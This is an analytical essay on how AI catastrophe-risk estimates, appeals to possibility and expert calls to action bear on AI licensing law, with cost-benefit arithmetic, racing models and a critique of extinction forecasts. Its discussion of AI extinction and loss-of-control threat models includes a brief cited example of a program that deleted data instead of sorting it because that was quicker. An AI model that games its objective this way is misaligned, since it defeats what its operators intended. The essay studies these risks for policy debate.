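# What Justifies AI Policy: Risk Estimates, the Mere Possibility of Catastrophe, and Calls to Action

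## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments have begun to write laws for the most capable AI systems, and part of the case for those laws is that such systems could one day cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so supporters of regulation cannot point to past cases. Instead, they cite estimates of its likelihood, the fact that nobody can rule it out, or the number of knowledgeable people who are alarmed. Critics doubt that any of these justifies a law that restricts what companies and researchers do. Much of the dispute arises because people use the words "risk", "doom", "catastrophe" and "proof" to mean different things.

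Suppose a legislator has to vote on whether to require a government licence for the release of any of the largest AI models. Similar measures have been proposed in the US. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would forbid anyone to deploy an AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without complying with a federal evaluation programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. Under a milder bipartisan House draft from that June, private auditors would examine models after training and no agency could veto a release, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Center for American Progress, a think tank,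 argues that the White House already runs the equivalent of a licensing regime without any statute behind it.

Three witnesses argue for the licence. A forecaster says, "I put the risk at 5%." A lawyer says, "You cannot rule it out." A campaigner says, "Hundreds of experts are asking for this."

Each has counterparts in the actual debate. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity over the next decade above 10%. His was one of several warnings from insiders in September 2026 (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Representative Greg Casar argued from possibility when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He said that building it "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans"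 but gave no probability (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders himself emphasized who is worried, saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The campaigner could also cite the petition that more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed in July, which asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

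The witnesses want the same vote, but different evidence would change their minds. If the forecaster's figure fell to one in a trillion, she ought to drop her support. The lawyer's claim would still hold, because one in a trillion is more than zero. The campaigner would have to reconsider only if the experts changed their minds. A person can also want government action while rejecting all three grounds. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence, yet he writes that "action is needed", because unpredictable software with powerful tools will do serious harm anyway.

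### Risk and the words for its size

Risk has two parts, the probability of a harm and its magnitude. For a cyclist, a puncture is likely but minor, while a fatal crash is unlikely but severe. Expected loss is the product of probability and magnitude, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, applies the same calculation to lives. He reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1% (meaning 0.1 percentage points), the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, given a world population of more than eight billion. Gowers says he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be, and he does not claim to know the probability of extinction, but his calculation requires only the size of the reduction.

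A tail risk is the risk of an outcome that is unlikely but extremely harmful, such as an asteroid strike that ruins harvests worldwide. Calling human extinction from AI a tail risk therefore takes a position on how likely it is. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom he criticizes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone between one in five and one in three. At those odds, extinction would be more likely than rolling a six with one die, and too likely to be called a tail risk.

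Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half the world would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Lawmakers set much lower thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a congressional draft that defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Extinction would claim about 160 million times as many victims as the draft's 50-person threshold. "A 5% chance of catastrophe" could refer to either event, and evidence for the smaller one does not support the larger. The smaller risk alone might still justify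 requiring a licence.

P(doom) is one person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The forecaster's p(doom) is 5% if she meant extinction or something close to it, but people do not always mean something that severe. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes the 10–25% figure attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the apparent probability of "something bad happening". The scenario he praises Amodei for laying out involves persistent botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, which is far less severe than the end of humanity.

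The figure also needs a time frame. Hubinger's covers ten years. Forecasters in the tournament at the centre of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, estimated the probability of extinction by 2100. Alexander, as Pinker points out, gave no time frame for his figure. The legislator therefore cannot average these numbers, however reliable each one is.

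The side that bears the burden of proof must supply evidence or argument, or it loses. If a prosecutor proves nothing, for example, the defendant goes free. Speakers confuse two such burdens in this dispute. The first applies in the debate over whether to pass the licence law. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, who must justify their probability estimates and answer the concern that these are too high. The second applies under the law once it is passed. A licence law requires a developer to satisfy the regulator before release, so the developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A bill that Anthropic drafted, described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), seems to place this second burden on the government, which could block a model only after finding an imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.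 A legislator could accept the burden of arguing for a law and still write one that requires companies to prove their case.

### Zero, negligible, small and unknown

Phrases like "a remote chance" can express four different claims about probability. The last column is based on an assumed population of eight billion and an event that kills everyone.

| Probability | What the speaker claims | Expected deaths |
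|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | It cannot happen, as an ordinary die cannot show a seven | 0 |
| Negligible, such as one in a trillion | It could happen, but no sensible plan would change because of it | 0.008 |
| Small, such as 1% | It probably won't happen, and it deserves a place in the plan | 80 million |
| Unknown | Nobody can defend a figure | No answer |

No fixed number separates "negligible" from "small". The line depends on the stakes and on the burden of the precaution. A one-in-a-million chance that a train runs late can be ignored, but a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and governments adopt many safety rules to save fewer. "Unknown" differs from the other three entries because it has no place on the scale between zero and 1%. Someone who truly does not know the probability has no basis for calling it low or high.

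People confuse the rows in both directions. The lawyer's "you cannot rule it out" denies only the top row. A listener may still conclude that there is a small chance, even though the lawyer gave no size. A critic who shows that nobody has a sound estimate has established the bottom row, but his audience may conclude that the risk is negligible. The word "only", as in "only 1%", also makes a small probability sound like none. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that 1% and 0.01% both seem low to most people. A 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000.

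*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that the risk of AI catastrophe could be negligible. It is aimed at people who distrust every particular story about AI killing everyone but keep a general worry of a percent or so. In large systems, the essay argues, probabilities have no natural floor at 1% and are often close to zero or one. For example, the chance that twenty fair coin tosses all land heads is slightly under one in a million. The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a modest person can give an estimate below 1%. But if a single head among the twenty were enough for disaster, the same coins would make disaster nearly certain. The example can't settle whether an AI catastrophe needs a long run of separate failures or just one, which is what the two camps disagree about.

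### From a worry to a licence

A risk estimate gives the likelihood of a harm, a statement of possibility claims only that the harm is conceivable, and a call to action, which is a public demand that governments or companies act on a risk, shows who is worried. None of these can substitute for another. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) grants that the insiders who warn of extinction believe what they say, but adds that their belief gives the rest of us no reason to share it. Their sincerity rules out advertising as an explanation for the warnings, but it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

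To know what the licence would do, the legislator needs an estimate of its risk reduction, which is how much a given policy lowers the probability of the harm. None of the three answers provides one. If the forecaster's 5% is correct and the licence brought it down to 4%, the expected saving would be 80 million lives. But the licence applies at release, and Hubinger's concern, as City AM reports it, is with AI systems that help to build more powerful successors. That work could go on inside a company for months with nothing released, so a rule about release might not lower the 5% at all. It could even raise the risk, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do to existential risk. Knowing the size of the danger does not help the legislator to judge which of these outcomes is likely. Warnings that recommend no action do not help either. When the Anthropic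 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Fortune (2026) complained that he had not said what the public should do.

A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises the harder question of whether a p(doom) is supposed to include people's efforts to prevent the doom. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate how much deflection would reduce that risk. AI has no such baseline. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so AI would not realistically advance without any safety work. The forecaster may therefore already be assuming some future regulation in her 5%, perhaps even a licence like the one under debate, and the legislator should ask her whether she is.

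People who disagree sharply about the probability of an AI catastrophe can favor similar policies. Pinker and Alexander argued publicly throughout the autumn of 2026 about whether AI might kill everyone. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock letter to the pair, Hollis Robbins (2026) notes that both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned.

### What each side holds against the other

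Critics of the catastrophe argument complain that its probabilities are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers", and Pinker's phrase, which Robbins quotes, is "moods with decimal points". These critics can accept that the danger may be real and still object to treating a number with no method behind it as if it were as reliable as an insurer's figure for car accidents.

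They also complain that the appeal to catastrophe makes disagreement look reckless. When everyone might die, a person who asks what the licence would cost small developers can seem to be weighing money against human survival. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes the problem as "extreme rhetoric" and technopanic, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. People who worry about catastrophe have a similar complaint, that they are ridiculed.

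People worried about AI complain that critics treat uncertainty as safety. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly, arguing that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and that uncertainty about a technology "should not foreclose regulation". He rejects ignoring a risk because we cannot measure it, but allows that regulation might be unjustified on other grounds, for instance if its harm to innovation probably outweighs the harm it prevents.

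Their other complaint is that waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. Tokson fears delay "until it is far too late", and Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the outset that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may arrive when nobody can use it. Delay has a bad history in other industries. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts how cigarette executives met in December 1953 and chose to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the science head-on. AlgorithmWatch contrasts this with the behavior of AI executives, who it says have followed a radically different strategy of talking about existential risk. The parallel is also imperfect because the tobacco companies were stalling against findings that already existed, whereas the dispute over AI extinction is about what to do before there are any.

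These complaints are compatible, because the probabilities can be guesses without the uncertainty being any comfort. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Another reader replied that a policy should also have to work if the risk turns out to be high, and that anyone who distrusts the forecasts should be just as hesitant to say that restrictions would increase the danger.

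## How an estimated risk is turned into a case for a policy

The forecaster's 5% is one of four numbers the legislator needs before voting on the licence. The others are the probability of extinction with the licence in place, the loss if extinction happens, and the cost of the licence. That cost includes inspectors, paperwork, and the value of the AI benefits that people would receive late or never because of the licence.

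Cost-benefit analysis combines the four. Call the probability without the policy p₀, the probability with it p₁, the loss L and the cost C. The policy is worth adopting if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The difference in brackets is the risk reduction. Dividing both sides by L shows that the policy's expected benefit exceeds its cost if it lowers the probability by more than C ÷ L. This break-even point helps a legislator who doesn't know how much the licence would lower the risk but is fairly sure it would be by more than some small amount.

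### A worked example

To compare deaths with dollars, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. Agencies infer such values mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

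Suppose the licence would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. The US has about 340 million people, so the licence would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. At $14.2 million each, they are worth about $4.8 trillion. If the licence cost $100 billion, the benefit would be 48 times the cost. The licence would break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 48,000.

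The $4.8 trillion covers only Americans, who account for about 4% of the eight million expected lives that Gowers calculated for the same cut in risk. He was defending a modest proposal, that mathematicians should work on AI safety, and he wrote that the work is worth doing "if" they can achieve the cut. The multiplication is easy, but it is hard to establish whether they can.

The loss in this example is also more than anyone could pay. Valuing every American at $14.2 million gives $4.8 quadrillion, well over 100 times what the country produces in a year. The official $14.2 million figure comes from what people give up to avoid small risks to themselves, so the rule is more trustworthy when the policy takes a small part of people's income than when it takes half.

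### What the money buys

The best-known economic study, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), avoids this problem by assuming that each dollar matters more as people have fewer of them. Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend on lowering the risk. He starts from the premise that removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the population, though he does not think 4% was necessarily the right amount.

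In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a decade, after which AI may kill everyone. Safety spending lowers the probability of extinction, with diminishing returns. Jones starts with a 1% risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then runs 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

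These percentages seem inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in decades of income, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the units matched, even the first dollar of spending in his baseline would buy less than 50 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The $100,000 is still an upper limit on what removing a 1% risk is worth, but how much of it a government should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

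In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a much better bargain, a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the first 0.1-point reduction would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times as much. Neither price is based on measurement. Jones chose his as a round number and varied it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, which they call "a low bar".

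If Shulman and Thornley's judgment is right, the package's benefits easily exceed its costs. They chose cautious accounting, with the lowest official value of a life at the time ($7 million) and a 7% annual discount on benefits, which they assumed would take ten years to arrive. The package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion before discounting and $646 billion after. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk and more typical accounting, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. The choice of accounting matters even when people agree about AI. The $100 billion policy in the earlier example breaks even if it reduces risk by 1 in 48,000, but under Shulman and Thornley's cautious rules it would need a reduction of about 1 in 6,500.

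Their result has little bearing on the licence, however. At most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in their itemized costs is for AI, and it pays for research into safety and governance. Most of the rest goes to pandemic defenses such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. A licence would stop or delay releases, so its main cost might never appear in a government budget.

### People who do not exist yet

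None of these calculations depends on valuing future generations, so a legislator who cares only about present voters can accept the argument. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the estimated benefit from $646 billion to about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

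Counting future people increases the loss and lowers the break-even point. Jones found that optimal spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP when he added one future generation the size of the present population. If the legislator counts everyone who might ever live, the loss becomes so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley think this "overshoots". Counting this way could lead a government to cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. They argue that voters would reject such a program, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk nearly as much with far more public support.

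### A high risk and a small reduction

The baseline probability matters to the rule only because it limits how much risk a policy can remove. If the risk of extinction were below 1 in 48,000, even a policy that eliminated it would not save enough American lives, in expectation, to justify a cost of $100 billion. If the forecaster's 5% is right, the licence would need to remove only about 1/2,400 of the risk to justify that cost.

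But a high p(doom) does not show that the licence would remove even that much. Imagine that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a contractor offers to deflect it with a giant magnet for $100 billion. The offer is worthless, however great the danger, because the magnet would not work. Anyone who argues that a policy is justified because the risk is high has assumed that the policy would work. That assumption is more reasonable for a government, which can inspect companies, fund research and negotiate treaties, than for one person deciding where to donate. When the chance of making a difference is tiny, the argument starts to resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a minute probability of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation.

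The reasons behind a p(doom) matter more than its size. Someone might put it at 95% because she thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. She may expect little from licensing, because examiners would have no reliable test to apply. Someone else might put it at 5% and think nearly all of the danger comes from careless companies skipping tests that work. He has the better case for licensing, even though his estimate is much lower.

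In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory's progress from automating programming with AI to building AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, if the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and develops stronger systems afterwards, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

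That would be a very good trade, but only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it lowers the danger. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful system, which accumulates over time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months and so adds to the first danger. If researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, the delay leaves people worse off than if development had continued at full speed.

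### The price of waiting

Delay also postpones whatever good the technology would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that a superintelligence under human control could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching gives the longer expected life whenever the chance that it kills everyone, x, satisfies

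(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the increase were only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would stop all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. That is more than 300 times the break-even point for the $100 billion licence. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by 0.08 points. A legislator could therefore misjudge the break-even point by a factor of hundreds, either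 by leaving out forgone benefits or by taking the most optimistic medical forecast at face value.

The choice between now and never is also artificial, as Bostrom recognizes. When he allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is typically a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and it achieves little if progress is very slow. In many of the cases he considers, he favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself. A licence required for release would delay deployment at roughly that stage, though it would leave internal use unrestricted.

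Readers raised a more basic objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom counts the length and quality of the lives of people who exist today, but many of those people also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, and would not trade these for a chance at 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he wanted to work out what follows from one part of ethics and does not endorse this narrow view as the whole. In earlier work that counted future generations, he found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. So the choice of whose lives to count can reverse the verdict on a long pause, though it hardly affects whether the $400 billion package passes.

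### When the policy adds to the danger

A policy can also raise the risk. In that case p₁ is larger than p₀, the left side of the rule is negative, and a larger loss makes the policy look worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to raise the risk. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. An early pause that seems pointless could also make people unwilling to accept a later one that they need.

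Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more general argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing technology remains exposed to them, though economists often assume it would be perfectly safe. Growth can bring defenses sooner and make people rich enough to pay for more safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a reason not to stop technological development in general, but it does not show that releasing a particular AI model a few months sooner is safer, because the release might add more danger than defense.

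The case for the licence depends heavily on whether it would lower or raise the risk. Suppose the legislator thinks that the licence has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, worth nearly $1 trillion to Americans, which easily justifies the licence's $100 billion cost. If the odds are 51 to 49, the expected reduction is 0.002 points, worth about $97 billion, which is slightly less than the cost. At even odds the licence is worth nothing. When the possible loss is this large, the argument that a licence would backfire is a much stronger objection than the cost of compliance.

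### One developer's risk or everyone's

An agency that grants licences has to judge one model at a time. It could assess the risk that model adds (its marginal risk) or the total risk once the model is released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and reports that many AI organizations increasingly rely on it. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies from the research organization GovAI, acknowledges that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk.

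Each company's marginal risk can be zero even when the total risk is not. Suppose that five companies are about to release systems built on the same design, and that there is a 5% chance that the design has a fatal flaw. If one company withdraws, the other four still release theirs and the risk is still 5%, so each company can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk. But if all five withdraw, the risk disappears. A regulator who judged each release only by its marginal risk would approve all five.

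Marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it started, though no single release looks alarming. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would reveal the rise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The GovAI analysis adds that a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so may still increase total risk. The amount of harmful medical advice, for example, tends to grow with the number of users, whatever the rival does.

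Companies have a serious argument against pausing alone. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that unconditional promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. This reasoning may well be correct for a single company, but every company can use it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Anthropic accepts this problem when it recommends that third parties hold all the leading developers to common standards.

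In a second model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan estimates how much such a common rule could reduce the risk. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same pace for all three, chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan again took the starting risk of 75% from the AI Futures Project, and he tuned the strength of the competition to produce the racing speed he had assumed, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

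The model also suggests that what a common rule covers matters as much as who signs it. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by moving faster. In the model, requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than a common pace would bring.

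A US licence binds companies in the US, so the government could face the same problem with other countries that Anthropic faces with other companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to address the usual objection to a moratorium, that each state would do better by defecting. It argues that a mutual moratorium can serve a government's own interests if the government believes the harm from losing control of a superintelligence would outweigh its expected gain from winning the race. A rival government that considers the danger negligible would not have this reason to stop, and the American legislator would then have to count the rival's progress as a disadvantage of the licence.

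## Whether estimates of extinction risk are reliable enough for policy

The cost-benefit rule requires a probability, and the forecaster has offered 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how she could convince a skeptic that the figure is right. They know of only three ways: she could show how often similar events have happened, derive the figure from a trustworthy model of the world, or ask the skeptic to trust her judgment. They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI, and that governments therefore shouldn't base laws on such figures.

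### Looking for precedents

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers to include might change the estimate by 20% or so, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to estimate this way. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so anyone forecasting Greece's exit had to decide whether to count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, defends such comparisons even for events that look unique. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to them in principle, but they think extinction from AI is much further from anything on record than a Greek exit was.

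The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate of extinction risk. *AI might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives doom a probability of a few percent. A commenter replied that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. Hubinger's estimate for a decade, more than 10%, is at least 10,000 times higher. He could answer that most mammals never had to share the planet with something more intelligent, and that the species that did have fared much worse. But the two sides disagree about whether AI will become that sort of rival, so they can't use the extinction data to settle which species to count.

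Tokson thinks forecasters can avoid this problem by splitting extinction into parts that do have precedents. The first is the development of AI that exceeds humans in general ability, for which he cites chess, Go and standardized tests. The second is the failure to make such a system share human goals. His examples include a program that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead, which was quicker. The third is the extinction of the species that loses control. His precedent is that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the risk of extinction.

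The precedents show that each step is possible, but estimating a probability also requires counting the cases in which things went well. Many more programs have sorted their data than deleted it, and plenty of species have survived alongside humans. Without those counts, people have to guess the probability of each step, and errors in the guesses compound. A reasonable person could defend probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% for the three steps, which give a risk of 1%, or 90%, 60% and 50%, which give 27%.

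Other attempts to split the risk have had the same trouble. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes a report in which Joe Carlsmith multiplied a series of such factors and got more than 10%. Reviewers used his model and got different probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four parts, then chooses values that reproduce the totals experts have already announced. Those totals range from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about extinction from AI. The legislator can't use a formula that fits both men to choose between them, but she can use it to find where they disagree, and evidence on that step might then change one man's estimate.

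The result of combining uncertain estimates also depends on how they are averaged. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The ordinary average is 2.8%, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four figures multiplied together, is only 0.3%. Bates argued in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a contest entry, that ordinary averages mislead when the inputs are this uncertain, and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6%. A commenter on the entry showed that geometric means can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time, the geometric mean gives heads and tails a probability of 9.9% each, which leaves about 80% unaccounted for.

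The ordinary average is the right one for the cost-benefit rule, because a death counts the same in the 10% case as in the others. But nine-tenths of the 2.8% comes from the 10% case. If the forecaster ruled out 10% as too high, her average would drop to 0.4%. A legislator who hears "about 3%" should therefore ask how much of it depends on the most pessimistic possibility, and what evidence supports that possibility.

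### Theory and judgment

A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimates. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it, and no one has a comparable theory of either. Several researchers have tried to predict how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain uses. Even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the system.

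That leaves judgment, which forecasters often can't fully explain. An investor might still reasonably follow someone who has been right many times before. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judgment has to draw on past cases or some theory, even when the forecaster can't explain it. If there is little to draw on, training and effort can't help much. Critics made the same complaint when Hubinger's figure reached the news. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that no established field has a track record of predicting AI extinction, but that most people would still take the figure for an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made a similar objection but changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", which shortens his deadline by about six years.

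### The 2022 tournament

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the most careful attempt to collect such judgments. It brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. For months the participants shared their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and the organizers paid those who succeeded. Because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, the organizers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The participants' estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

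| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In a discussion at The Studies Show, a podcast, a listener quoted a passage from the tournament's report that gives the AI experts' median as 3.9%. By either figure, the typical expert thought extinction roughly ten times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. In a population of eight billion, the medians in the table equal 240 million expected deaths for the experts and 30 million for the superforecasters.

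Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in the forecasters' written reasons than in their numbers. Hardly any of the forecasters used a quantitative model. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Few forecasters changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If either group had had strong evidence, months of paid persuasion should have brought the two closer. Their continued disagreement suggests that the evidence was weak, though it doesn't show which group was wrong.

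Reciprocal scoring has worked well in other fields, including predictions about the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it did as well as ordinary scoring. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. But the 2022 medians are now public, so forecasters in a future tournament could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little. Their closer agreement would look like progress even if their forecasts were no more accurate.

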